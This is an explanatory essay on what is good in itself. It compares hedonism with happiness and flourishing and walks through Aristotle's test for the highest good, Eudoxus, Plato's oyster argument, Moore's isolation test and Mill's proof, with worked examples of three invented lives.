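# What is good in itself: pleasure, happiness or flourishing, and how hard it is to specify hedonistic value

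## The question and the three candidate answers

Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. The name comes from *hēdonē*, Greek for pleasure. Aristippus, a student of Socrates, and later Epicurus taught versions of it in Greece. Heathwood (2013), in *Hedonism*, traces an older version to Cārvāka in India, around 600 BCE. Hedonism's best-known modern defenders are Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, the doctrine was really popular only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and philosophers who discuss it now rarely endorse it.

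Most critics of hedonism accept that pleasure has some value but deny that it is the only thing good in itself. Some propose happiness instead, meaning a lasting state of mind, and others propose flourishing, meaning a life lived well by some standard other than how it feels.

### Good in itself, and good for what it brings

Money is good to have only because of what it buys, such as medicine, and medicine is good because it restores health. People differ on why health is good. One person values it because illness hurts and a sound body lets her enjoy her days. Another values it because it lets her work and look after her children. Someone else may think health needs no further justification because being healthy is itself a good way to be.

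Money and medicine have instrumental value, the value a thing has because of what it brings about or prevents. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself, apart from anything it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the usual reason for thinking that something has intrinsic value: if one thing is good only because of another, and that one only because of something further, the chain must end in something whose goodness does not come from anything else. Tilley's *Hedonism* (2012) names John Dewey and Sidney Hook among the philosophers who thought instead that nothing has value in abstraction from everything else. Hedonists and their main rivals all reject that position, but they disagree about where the chain ends.

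A single thing can have both kinds of value, and one can be positive while the other is negative. The pain of a dog bite is bad in itself, but it may do some good if it teaches the victim to avoid dogs. So a hedonist can value many things besides pleasure for their effects, including painful ones such as a tonsillectomy, which is Tilley's example. A hedonist also doesn't have to pursue enjoyment all day, since, as Mill observed, some people enjoy their lives most when they aim at something else.

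### Good for someone, and good without qualification

If the healthy person is a villain, his health is good for him, but it is much less clear that it makes the world better. Well-being, also called "welfare" or "prudential value", is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Impersonal value is the value a thing has when it is simply good, or good "from the point of view of the universe", a phrase Lin (2024) uses in *Prudential Value and Impersonal Value*. One can be a hedonist about well-being, impersonal value, or both.

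The difference matters because an argument may succeed for well-being and fail for impersonal value, or the reverse. Many people find it hard to believe that something could benefit a person who is wholly unmoved by it. That thought supports hedonism about well-being, at least if enjoying something means being moved by it. It does not support hedonism about impersonal value because, as Heathwood observes, the universe cannot be moved by anything. The British philosopher W. D. Ross compared two worlds with equal totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other the reverse. Most people prefer the world where the virtuous are happy. If they are right, pleasure and pain alone do not determine how good a world is, but a hedonist about well-being can consistently accept that.

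G. E. Moore's comparison of a beautiful world with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone ever sees, also concerns impersonal value. Most of the other famous cases concern well-being, including Plato's life of an oyster, which has pleasure but no thought or memory, and Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies whatever experiences its user likes. Disputes over happiness and flourishing are mostly about well-being too. Bentham's arithmetic moves from well-being to impersonal value, since he wanted legislators to count the pleasures and pains of everyone their laws affect. Aristotle is hard to classify. Commentators often describe his subject as the good for a human being, and Hurka (2020), in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, complains that they rarely explain what they mean by "for".

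Hurka's complaint extends beyond Aristotle. He compares two arguments that we ought to promote only pleasure. In the longer one, a moralist reasons that we ought to promote what is simply good, that only what is good for individuals is simply good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. In the shorter one, the moralist skips the middle step and claims directly that only pleasure is simply good. Hurka doubts that the extra step adds anything. He thinks that "good for you", where it expresses a value at all, amounts to "simply good" plus some description, such as "and a state of you". Abma, in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, judges that such conceptual arguments have not been decisive on either side. Even on Hurka's view, how much good one life contains is a different question from how good a whole world is, and that difference is enough to distinguish Ross's worlds from Nozick's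 machine.

### All pleasure, and only pleasure

Hedonism about value combines two claims:

- All pleasure is intrinsically good.
- Only pleasure is intrinsically good.

The claims that only pleasure is good in itself and that all pleasure is good in itself each have a counterpart about pain and badness. They need separate treatment because different cases count against them. To refute the "only" claim, a critic needs two lives or worlds that contain the same pleasure and pain but differ in value, as Ross's worlds are meant to. Refuting the "all" claim requires a pleasure that adds nothing good, and the usual candidate is a torturer's delight in his work. A hedonist will answer that the cruelty is monstrous but the delight, taken by itself, is still good, or at least good for the torturer. This reply is easier to accept about well-being than about impersonal value, because part of what offends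 people about a happy torturer is that he benefits from what he does.

Someone who gives up one claim can keep the other. A person who keeps "all" but drops "only" thinks that pleasure is one good among several, which is a common view. Someone who drops "all" instead thinks that nothing is good without pleasure, but that pleasure must also meet some further condition, such as not coming from a bad deed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* includes this second view as a fallback for hedonists, though one that makes a concession.

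### A claim about motives

Psychological hedonism is the claim that people ultimately pursue everything for their own pleasure or to escape their own pain. Bentham asserted it in the opening sentences of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, alongside a claim about what we ought to do. The two claims are distinct, because people might want only pleasure and be mistaken in wanting only that, or pleasure might be the only good even though many people pursue fame for its own sake.

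A psychological hedonist can admit that people help one another, enjoy doing so, and want many things besides pleasure, because the thesis concerns only ultimate desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. People may deceive themselves about what their ultimate desires are. Few people dispute the weak version of the thesis, that pleasure and pain often influence behaviour. The strong version, that only pleasure and pain influence behaviour, faces obvious counterexamples, such as the soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, or the dying person who clings to life while expecting little from it but pain.

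Defenders of psychological hedonism can always suggest a hidden motive. Perhaps the soldier wanted half a second of pleasure in his own heroism. But being able to invent such a motive is no reason to believe he had it, and if every possible choice fits the theory, no observation could count against it. People often take pleasure in getting what they wanted, but this does not show that they wanted it for the pleasure. In Tilley's illustration, James's mother lectures him whenever he visits home, but it does not follow that he visits for the lecture.

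Even if psychological hedonism were true, it would not establish hedonism about well-being without the further premise that only what people desire for its own sake is good for them. Sidgwick, unlike most of the great hedonists, rejected this whole argument.

### Pleasure, happiness, flourishing

Pleasure, the hedonist's candidate, is something a person feels. Heathwood's examples include bodily pleasures such as chocolate and sex, but also falling in love, finding something out and reading a novel. Philosophers disagree about whether these experiences are pleasures because they share a certain feeling or because the person having them likes them. In the simplest version of hedonism, a life is as good as the sum of its pleasant episodes minus the sum of its unpleasant ones. On this view, a friend's secret contempt doesn't make a person's life worse if it never affects their experience.

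"Happiness" can mean a life that goes well, which is how translators of Greek philosophy have often used it, but the candidate here is a psychological condition, roughly the opposite of depression. Some philosophers identify this condition with life satisfaction, a person's own favourable judgement of their life as a whole. Others identify it with the person's overall emotional state, including moods that affect how they experience everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) gives two cases that distinguish pleasure, emotional state and life satisfaction. A deeply distressed woman keeps herself so busy that most of her hours are pleasant, but she breaks down in tears in the odd quiet moment. She has plenty of pleasure but a poor emotional state. A suffering artist cares little about how she feels and affirms her life wholeheartedly, so she has life satisfaction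 but little pleasure or emotional well-being. Calling someone happy in any of these ways only describes their state of mind. Happiness becomes a rival to hedonism when someone adds that this state is what makes a life good. Mill saw no rivalry, because he took happiness to consist in pleasure and the absence of pain.

Flourishing, or *eudaimonia*, is living and acting well as a human being, and Aristotle took it to be the highest good. It is an objective condition of a life, so neither pleasure nor satisfaction guarantees it. A contented couch potato may have what he wants and enjoy it, but on this view he is not flourishing. Objective list theory, a related modern view, holds that several things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives knowledge of important matters, friendship and pleasure as examples, so a defender of flourishing can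 count pleasure as a good too.

The standard division of theories, from Derek Parfit, also includes desire theories, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Desire theorists matter to the debate mainly for their objections and their accounts of pleasure.

### Three lives

Three invented people live equally long.

Ines is a gifted cook who runs a crowded restaurant. She takes intense pleasure in the noise, the food and the late nights. She is also anxious about money and about the friends she hasn't kept up with, and she stays busy partly to avoid thinking about these worries.

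Tomas looks after a car park and spends his evenings watching television. He has few intense pleasures and hardly ever suffers. He is at ease with himself and with how things are. He has learned and created little, and he has no close friends.

Ruth is a doctor who set up a clinic in a poor district and cares for her disabled brother at home. She is good at both and devoted to them, but often worn out. She is steady despite the strain, and when she thinks about her life she approves of it.

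Suppose that pleasure and pain come in units, and that a typical week brings Ines 90 units of pleasure and 40 of pain, Tomas 40 and 5, and Ruth 60 and 45. Their net pleasure is then 50 for Ines, 35 for Tomas and 15 for Ruth. A judge who goes by emotional state will prefer Tomas, and one who goes by flourishing will prefer Ruth.

| What is good in itself | Best life | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
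| Pleasure, less pain | Ines | Tomas | Ruth |
| Happiness, as emotional state | Tomas | Ruth | Ines |
| Flourishing | Ruth | Ines | Tomas |

A majority vote among the three candidate answers produces no overall winner, because Ines beats Tomas on two of the three rankings, Tomas beats Ruth on two, and Ruth beats Ines on two. The happiness ranking is also uncertain, because Ruth may rank above Tomas if happiness is life satisfaction alone.

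### What a hedonist has to specify

The pleasure ranking, too, depends on an assumption, namely that one unit of pain cancels exactly one unit of pleasure. Let *w* be the number of units of pleasure needed to make up for one unit of pain. Then Ines's week is worth 90 − 40*w* and Tomas's is worth 40 − 5*w*, so Tomas overtakes her when *w* exceeds 10/7, or about 1.43. The ranking can also change with *w* at 1 if, as Mill thought, some pleasures are of higher quality. If all of Ruth's pleasures are of the higher kind and count double, while the others' count once, her score is 120 − 45 = 75 and she comes first. So three people who call themselves hedonists could agree on every fact about these lives and each choose a different one.

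"Pleasure is the good" is therefore not yet a specification, a statement of what is good that is exact enough to rank any two lives or outcomes. To have one, a hedonist must decide:

- Whether the theory is about well-being, impersonal value or both.
- Whose pleasure counts. It might be only one's own, or that of all human beings, or that of every creature able to feel any.
- What makes an experience a pleasure, how it feels or the attitude its subject takes to it.
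- Whether painless calm is itself a pleasure, as Epicurus thought, or merely the zero point. Many hedonists stretch the word "pleasure" to cover the absence of pain. If the two are really separate goods, the theory has two basic values instead of one and loses much of its simplicity.
- What fixes the value of a pleasure. Bentham's answer, leaving aside effects and probabilities, was intensity and duration. Mill added quality, and critics have asked ever since whether someone who does so still values only pleasure.
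- Whether pleasure and pain belong on one scale, and if so at what rate they trade.
- How moments add up to a life, and lives to an outcome. Some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one with the same total that goes downhill, which a simple sum cannot register.

A hedonist can sometimes rank two lives without using numbers. As Tilley notes, people can often see that one thing is more pleasant than another without being able to say whether it is twice as pleasant. That is enough to rank two lives when one has both more pleasure and less pain. But Ines has more than twice Tomas's pleasure and eight times his pain, so to rank their lives a hedonist needs at least a rough idea of how much pleasure outweighs a given amount of pain.

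## Aristotle's test for the highest good

Hedonists and their main rivals agree that reasons for wanting things come to an end somewhere. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (I.1, I.2 and I.7), Aristotle offered a procedure for finding out where. He asked what people pursue each thing for, graded the things by the answers, and then checked whether whatever reached the top grade would be enough by itself to make a life good. He concluded that only flourishing passes. Eudoxus, a mathematician and astronomer of Plato's time, had already used similar reasoning to argue for pleasure.

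### Three grades of end

An end is whatever an activity is for. The end of medicine is health, and the end of shipbuilding is a ship. Many activities serve other activities. Bridle-makers work for riders, cavalry riders serve a general's strategy, and generals serve the statesman, who directs the other arts in the city. Aristotle held that the higher ends in such a chain are worth more than the lower ones, because people pursue the lower ones for the sake of the higher.

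In I.7 he sorts ends into three grades:

- People choose wealth, flutes and tools only for the sake of something else.
- People choose honour, pleasure, understanding and the virtues for themselves, but also for the sake of flourishing.
- People choose flourishing always for itself and never for the sake of anything else.

Aristotle tests whether people choose something for itself by asking whether they would still choose it if nothing came of it. They would still choose pleasure and honour, but they also choose them believing that both will help them flourish. Nobody tries to flourish in order to be honoured. Flourishing is therefore a final end, something people pursue for its own sake and never for anything further. Aristotle's word for "final", *teleion*, can also mean "complete", which is the word used in the translation in *Book 1*.

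His other criterion is self-sufficiency. Something is self-sufficient if, by itself, it makes a life desirable and lacking in nothing. Because human beings are social, Aristotle has in mind a life shared with parents, children, friends and fellow citizens, not a solitary one. He excludes friends of friends, because otherwise the circle would have no end. On his view, the main candidates fare as follows.

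| | Would people choose it if nothing came of it? | Do they also choose it for something further? | Is it enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | No | Yes | No |
| Honour | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pleasure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flourishing | Yes | No | Yes |

Aristotle defines the grades partly by what is *worth* pursuing, so we can't determine a thing's grade just from what people in fact want. A miser wants money for its own sake, but that wouldn't put wealth in a higher grade.

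It is also doubtful that a good is better for being desirable only for itself. In Plato's *Republic*, the best kind of good is desirable both in itself and for its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* contrasts this with Aristotle's view that the highest good cannot be desirable for the sake of anything else. Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, remarks drily that Aristotle seems to think it beneath the dignity of the most godlike activities to be useful. Plato's position is easier to defend, since a friendship is no worse in itself because it leads to a job.

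Flourishing passes the test partly because of what the word means. Aristotle admits that calling it the chief good sounds like a platitude. According to Ackrill's *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (1980), the Greek word means something close to "the best possible life", so people can all want it while disagreeing about what it is. A hedonist can therefore agree that everyone seeks flourishing and add that the best possible life is the most pleasant one. Flourishing would then consist in pleasure, and choosing pleasure "for the sake of flourishing" would not mean choosing it for the sake of something else.

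### From many chains to one end

The opening sentence of I.2 has puzzled commentators for decades. Aristotle asks us to suppose that there is some end we want for itself, and that we want everything else for its sake. He also asks us to suppose that we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, since then the process would go on for ever and our desire would be "empty and vain". He concludes that this end would clearly be the chief good.

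Every chain of purposes can stop somewhere without all of them stopping at the same thing. Ines, the restaurant owner, buys fish to cook it, and cooks because she enjoys it. She telephones an old friend because she cares about the friendship. The first chain stops at enjoyment and the second at friendship. Many readers have taken Aristotle to argue that because every chain stops at some end, there must be some one end at which every chain stops. Logicians call this mistake a quantifier shift, because it reverses the order of "every" and "some". Feser (2011), in *On some alleged quantifier shift fallacies, Part III*, quotes Harry Gensler as attributing it to Aristotle, and Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach made the same charge.

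Hardie replies that Aristotle need not be claiming to prove that there is only one end we want for itself, since his sentence begins with "if". Aristotle is right that people who want some things for the sake of others must want something for itself. He then suggests that if there were just one such thing, knowing about it would help us to live, as a target helps an archer.

Ackrill objected that if Aristotle is merely supposing that there is a single end, he has no reason to include the remark about endless chains, which argues that not everything is for the sake of something else. Ackrill concluded that Aristotle did offer the remark as a proof that there is a single end, and that taken alone it fails. But he thought the concept of flourishing could rescue the conclusion. If flourishing by definition includes everything people want for its own sake, then whatever they do for one of those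 things they also do for flourishing.

Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, developing a neglected proposal by Michael Wedin, found a use for the remark that does not require a fallacy. Let *Pxy* mean that people pursue *x* because of *y*, where *y* may be *x* itself. Aristotle then has two premises:

- There is a universal end, one for the sake of which people pursue every end: ∃*x*∀*y* *Pyx*.
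- There is a stopping point, an end that people do not pursue for the sake of any *other* end: ∃*x*∀*y*(*y* ≠ *x* → ¬*Pxy*).

Neither premise implies the other, but together they imply that there is exactly one universal end, which is also the only stopping point. Let *a* be a universal end. People pursue every other end for the sake of *a*, so no other end is a stopping point. Since there is a stopping point, it must be *a*. If a different end *b* were also universal, people would pursue *a* for the sake of *b*, and *a* would not be a stopping point. So the remark about endless chains ensures that there is at most one universal end.

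This makes the main inference valid, but Aristotle still has to show that a universal end exists. Vranas notes that his support for it comes from the hierarchy of arts. Aristotle argues that politics directs all the other arts, so its end must include theirs. Hardie's examples make the hierarchy look much less tidy. People ride for enjoyment as well as for war, and riding and bridle-making can serve each other, since riders use bridles and a bridle-maker may ride to work.

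Such circles also undermine Aristotle's argument that there must be a stopping point. Someone might work to pay for holidays, take holidays to recover her strength, and want her strength for work. She has only three ends, not infinitely many, yet none of them is a stopping point. One might exclude circles by appealing to Aristotle's principle that an end is worth more than whatever serves it. But Vranas points out that, taken strictly, the principle would also rule out pursuing anything because of itself, since nothing is worth more than itself. He concludes that Aristotle did commit a fallacy, though a subtler one than his critics alleged.

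Aristotle claims that desire would be futile if we chose everything for the sake of something else, in an endless chain. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, argues that this claim appears false as it stands but is plausible as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology.

Other scholars avoid the quantifier shift by reading Aristotle's conclusion differently. *Revisiting the Boy-and-Girl Fallacy at Nicomachean Ethics I 2* (2021) follows one manuscript's version of the conclusion. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* takes him to be describing a branching tree of activities with one highest end at the top, while leaving open that there are other trees with other highest ends. I.7 gives this reading some support, because Aristotle allows there that we might have several ends, which would then all be "the goods achievable by action". But if this reply is right,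 I.2 gives no reason to think that a whole life has one highest good.

A hedonist faces the same difficulty. If people need no further reason to do something for pleasure, then pleasure is something they seek for its own sake. It doesn't follow that people who seek knowledge or friendship ultimately do so for pleasure.

### One activity or all the goods together

Hardie distinguished an inclusive end from a dominant one. A person with an inclusive end has a plan that fits together the various things she wants and gives more room to the ones that matter most. A person with a dominant end puts one object above everything else, as Disraeli did with political ambition or Henry James with the novel. Hardie thought that Aristotle confused the two. In Hardie's view, Aristotle should have said that flourishing is inclusive, and sometimes came close to saying so, but his official view gives the supreme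 place to philosophical contemplation. Hardie objects that the best life cannot consist in sacrificing every other object to gain one, "even for philosophy".

Ackrill read Aristotle as an inclusivist, for whom flourishing is the most final end because it includes all the others. On this reading, one thing can be for the sake of another by being part of it. In an example Vranas takes from C. D. C. Reeve, a musician may play the cello for its own sake and also as her part in a string quartet. Buying strings might be a means to producing the quartet, but her playing is part of it. Similarly, pleasure and honour can be ends in themselves and still be for the sake of flourishing, because they are parts of it.

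Kraut (1987), in *Ends and Intrinsic Goods in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, objects that Aristotle gives no examples of choosing something for the sake of a whole made up of itself and something else. He adds that such a relation would not explain why anything is desirable. Saying that honour belongs to a collection of goods hardly helps someone who wonders what is good about honour. Kraut instead proposes two dominant ends. Contemplation is the end of the philosophical life and gives perfect happiness, while political activity is the end of the political life and gives a secondary kind of happiness. His later book, *Aristotle on the Human Good* (1991), identifies happiness with a single type of good, excellent activity of the rational soul, and places all other goods beneath it.

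Much of the dispute is about how to read one sentence on self-sufficiency. Aristotle calls flourishing the most desirable of all things, "not being counted together" with other goods, and adds that if we did count it with them, even the smallest extra good would make it more desirable. Gottlieb, in *Aristotle's Ethics*, explains that the Greek construction can mean either "*since*" or "*when*" we do not count it with other goods. Inclusivists, who hold that flourishing contains every good, prefer "since", because nothing is then left to add. But no life contains every instance of honour or pleasure, so they must mean every *type* of good, and then it is hard to say what adding "the least of goods" would amount to. Their opponents prefer "when", because they hold that flourishing is one activity, better than any other single good, to which other goods can still be added. But flourishing plus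 something else would then be more desirable than flourishing alone, which is an odd thing to say about an ultimate goal.

Gottlieb suggests that flourishing is something like quality of life rather than a quantity. Enlarging a square with an L-shaped border makes it bigger but no more square. If flourishing resembles being square, it makes no sense to talk of maximising it, and Bentham's sort of arithmetic could not apply.

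Self-sufficiency doesn't decide between the inclusive and dominant readings. Gasser-Wingate points out in *Aristotle on Self-Sufficiency, External Goods, and Contemplation* that a life might lack nothing because flourishing contains many goods, or it might lack nothing *of significance* because virtuous activity matters more than anything else. On either reading, a flourishing person needs friends, health and some money, either as parts of flourishing or as conditions for acting well. There are also intermediate readings. Richardson (1992) suggests that people might seek virtue, honour and pleasure both for themselves and for the sake of contemplation, and seek all four for the sake of flourishing. Lear (2004) argues in *Happy Lives and the Highest Good* that morally virtuous action can be for the sake of contemplation by resembling it, even when it doesn't lead to more contemplation.

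On Ackrill's reading, pleasure can be part of the highest good, while on Kraut's it is a lesser good outside it. The dispute hardly arises for hedonists. If only pleasure is good in itself, then an end that includes everything good in itself contains only pleasure, so it is also a single kind of good.

### Eudoxus's case for pleasure

In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle reports four arguments by which Eudoxus tried to show that pleasure is the highest good. Aristotle says people believed these arguments more because of Eudoxus's character than for their own merits. Eudoxus was remarkably self-controlled, so nobody suspected him of making excuses for his own habits.

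Eudoxus observed that all animals, rational and non-rational, pursue pleasure. He argued that each creature finds its own good just as it finds its own food, so what they all aim at must be good for all of them, and must be the highest good. Warren (2009), in *Aristotle on Speusippus on Eudoxus on Pleasure*, shows that this argument is incomplete. As Aristotle reports it, Eudoxus claims neither that animals aim only at pleasure nor that pleasure is the only thing they all aim at. Alexander of Aphrodisias, a later commentator on Aristotle, seems to have noticed the gap, since in his version no other good is so widely chosen. But being the most widely chosen good would not make pleasure the only good, or even the best one. Warren thinks the argument improves if one assumes that nature fits animals to pursue what suits them. For example, a cat that enjoys the fire stays warm, and is better off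 for it, without having to think about it. But there is no clear sign that Eudoxus assumed this, and the assumption suggests that warmth, as well as pleasure, is good for the cat.

Aristotle accepted the weaker conclusion that pleasure is *a* good. Intelligent creatures also pursue pleasure, which critics overlooked when they dismissed it as something only beasts and children chase.

Eudoxus also argued that because every creature avoids pain in itself, every creature should choose its opposite, pleasure. Speusippus, Plato's nephew, replied that a thing can have more than one opposite. The larger, for example, is opposed to both the smaller and the equal. Pain might be opposed to both pleasure and a neutral state, in which case pleasure could also be bad. Aristotle answers that if both were bad, people would avoid both, but they plainly avoid pain as bad and choose pleasure as good. This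 is a fair reply about pleasure, but it leaves room for other goods, since ignorance may also be bad in itself and have knowledge as its opposite.

Eudoxus came closest to Aristotle's own test when he claimed that no one asks what the point of pleasure is. He reasoned that whatever we choose for itself, and not for the sake of anything else, is most worth choosing, and that everyone admits we choose pleasure this way. If Ines says she cooks for money, we can ask what the money is for, but if she says she cooks because she enjoys it, asking what the enjoyment is for sounds foolish.

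In I.7 Aristotle denies that pleasure has this special position, since people also choose it for the sake of flourishing. They choose it for everyday ends too, as when a worker takes an enjoyable evening off to be fresh in the morning, but a hedonist can accept this because pleasure can be useful as well as good in itself. A bigger difficulty for hedonism is that people seem to choose other things for their own sake too. In a passage that Hardie quotes, Aristotle lists seeing, remembering, knowing and having the virtues as things we would choose even if they brought no pleasure. Someone may want to know whether her missing brother is alive even if she expects the truth to be terrible, and her reason makes sense without any mention of enjoyment. To deal with such cases, a hedonist needs a further argument that only pleasure is good in itself, such as the one Mill tried to give.

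Finally, Eudoxus observed that adding pleasure to any good, such as a just action, makes it more worth choosing. Aristotle thought this showed only that pleasure is one good among others, because every good is more worth having with another good than alone. He added that Plato had used the same kind of argument to prove that pleasure is not the highest good.

### The oyster's life

That argument comes from Plato's *Philebus*, a dialogue about whether pleasure or wisdom is the good. Socrates and Protarchus, who defends pleasure, first agree that the good must be perfect and sufficient, and that every intelligent being must pursue it. Socrates then proposes to examine a life of pleasure without any wisdom and a life of wisdom without any pleasure. If either life contained the good, that life would lack nothing.

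Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would need anything else if he had the greatest pleasures all his life. Protarchus answers, "If I have enjoyment, I have everything." Socrates replies that without intelligence, Protarchus could not know that he was enjoying himself. Without memory he would keep nothing of past pleasures, and without the power to calculate he could not look forward to any. Socrates says this would be the life of an oyster, and Protarchus has no answer.

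Socrates next describes a life with complete knowledge and memory but neither pleasure nor pain. Protarchus doesn't want that life either, and thinks everyone would prefer a mixture of pleasure and wisdom to either one alone. Philebus, the hedonist after whom Plato named the dialogue, points out that this argument rules out human wisdom for first place as well as pleasure. Socrates concedes first place to the mixed life, then argues that mind has a better claim than pleasure to second place.

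A hedonist can say that wisdom improves the life of pleasure by making it more pleasant. Suppose an oyster enjoys 50 units of pleasure a week. With memory and foresight, it may gain another 10 from recalling past pleasures and anticipating new ones. If the new life is better, hedonism can explain why by pointing to the extra pleasure. To show that wisdom is good in itself, one must compare the oyster's original life with a thoughtful life that also contains exactly 50 units. Socrates tries to prevent the hedonist's reply by granting the oyster "the greatest pleasures" throughout, but it is hard to imagine an oyster having anything other than dim pleasures.

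Many people will still prefer the life with thought and memory when both lives contain the same amount of pleasure. A hedonist must say that they are misled, perhaps because in real life thought nearly always protects us from pain and leads to further pleasures. This reply is consistent, but some readers will not believe it.

The demand for sufficiency is a weaker argument against hedonism than Plato and Aristotle supposed. Aristotle restates it in Book 10, where he says that nothing can be the highest good if adding anything good in itself makes it more desirable. Hedonists deny that wisdom is good in itself, so on their view adding it to a life without changing the pleasure adds no value. Anyone who assumes that it does add value is assuming that hedonism is false. A pleasant life would be better with more pleasure, but that can't count against pleasure either, because the same objection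 would apply to any good that comes in amounts.

### Moore's isolation test

G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), quoted the oyster passage at length and turned Plato's method into a general test of intrinsic value, which was to consider what value a thing would have if it existed absolutely alone. Aristotle also considered a thing by itself, but he asked whether it would make a whole life lack nothing. Moore asked only whether the thing would have any value, and how much, so pleasure might fail Aristotle's test and still pass Moore's.

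Moore applied the method to two worlds that no one ever sees, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful world to exist. If he was right, something other than pleasure matters to how good a world is, because neither world contains any pleasure.

Henry Sidgwick, Moore's teacher at Cambridge, had considered almost the same case and taken the opposite view. He thought no one would consider it rational to try to produce beauty in nature apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes their views on what goodness is as close, so their disagreement is hard to trace to a deeper difference on that question.

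Sidgwick's verdict seems safer, because it is hard to picture an unseen landscape without imagining yourself looking at it. Even Moore, in *Principia Ethica*, thought the value of unseen beauty tiny compared with that of someone's enjoyment of beauty. By the time of his *Ethics* (1912), he believed that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling.

Even if unseen beauty is worthless, beauty may still add to the value of enjoying a beautiful thing. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. Suppose a landscape alone is worth 0 and the pleasure of looking at it, taken alone, is worth 1. Appreciating the real landscape might still be worth 10. Testing each part alone would not reveal this, so one must also test the whole. For the same reason, Socrates cannot infer from the mixed life that wisdom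 alone has value, even if adding wisdom to a pleasant life makes that life better in itself.

### Wanting something for itself

A further objection to tests that ask what people want for its own sake is that a thing can be valuable as an end and still owe its value to something else. In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard separated two contrasts that philosophers often treat as one. The first is between valuing something as an end and valuing it as a means. The second is between things that are good in themselves and things that get their goodness from another source. One of her examples is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which people may choose partly for its own sake, but only if it is of some use for frying.

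Eudoxus was right that people want pleasure as an end. But Korsgaard, following Kant, could accept this and still say that pleasure is good only under certain conditions. A torturer wants his delight for its own sake, yet one can still ask whether it is good. Conversely, if Moore was right about the beautiful world, something could be good in itself even though nobody ever wanted it.

Asking what people want things for is therefore most useful for eliminating candidates. Someone who thinks that wealth is the highest good may change her mind when asked what she would do with the money. Such questions can also turn up apparent counterexamples to hedonism, such as the woman who wants the truth about her brother. But they cannot prove that only one thing is good in itself, and when two careful people disagree about a case, as Moore and Sidgwick did, the questions give them no further way to settle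 it. Even if pleasure alone passed all the tests, a hedonist would still need to know how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain in order to rank Ines and Tomas, and the tests don't provide that.

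## Arguments that only pleasure is good in itself

Few people dispute that pleasure is good in itself, so the harder task for a hedonist is to show that nothing else is. *An Argument for Hedonism* (Moen 2016) defends these claims as separate premises. Older hedonists often did not separate them, so evidence for the first could be mistaken for evidence for the second.

### Newborn animals

Epicurus appealed to the behaviour of creatures too young to have learned anything. Diogenes Laertius, the ancient biographer of the philosophers, reports in *Vitae philosophorum* that Epicurus offered as proof the fact that living things welcome pleasure and resist pain from birth, "by the prompting of nature and apart from reason". Scholars call this the cradle argument:

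1. Newborn animals seek pleasure and avoid pain.
2. They do so by nature, before reasoning or upbringing can mislead them.
3. What a creature seeks by nature, before anything can mislead it, is its highest good.
4. So pleasure is the highest good.

Eudoxus had already observed that all animals pursue pleasure. Epicurus focuses on newborns, so he can add that adults who prize fame or wealth learned to do so from other people, whereas babies cry when hungry without being taught.

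The Stoics held instead that a newborn's first impulse is to preserve itself, and that pleasure is a by-product. Seneca's examples were a child learning to stand, who keeps getting up in tears after each fall, and a tortoise on its back, which he said feels no pain but struggles until it is on its feet again. A hedonist may suspect that the tortoise is uncomfortable. Cicero objected that even if babies do want pleasure, the pleasure they want is not the painless calm that Epicurus ranked highest.

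The argument depends most on the claim that untaught impulses reveal the highest good. Newborns don't seek knowledge or justice, but they have no idea what these are, so their indifference is not evidence against either being good in itself. Epicurus also held that we choose the virtues for the sake of pleasure, as we take medicine for health, but this is a claim about adults, and nothing about newborns supports it.

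### Mill's proof

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), warned that ultimate ends do not admit of proof in the ordinary sense, and then offered the best substitute he thought possible:

1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
2. Each person desires their own happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to all persons together.
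4. People desire nothing for its own sake except as part of their happiness.
5. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

Mill supported the first step by comparing desire with sight. He argued that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that the sole evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Moore and many others replied that "visible" means "able to be seen", while "desirable" means "worth desiring", and people desire plenty of things that are not worth desiring. But 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) points out that Mill writes "only proof" about sight and "sole evidence" about desire, and evidence can fall short of proof. If happiness were not worth having, all of humanity would have made the same mistake, which is possible but hard to believe.

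Sayre-McCord (2001) develops this defence in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*. On his reading, desiring something is like seeing it as good. Sight gives us both the concept of colour and our evidence about which things are coloured, and desire does the same for value, though both can mislead. This reading also helps Mill answer an objection from Heathwood, who argues that the move from desire to value undermines hedonism. If only what a person desires for its own sake is good for her, then the desire theory, not hedonism, is the basic truth about well-being. Mill can reply that desire is evidence of value and does not create it.

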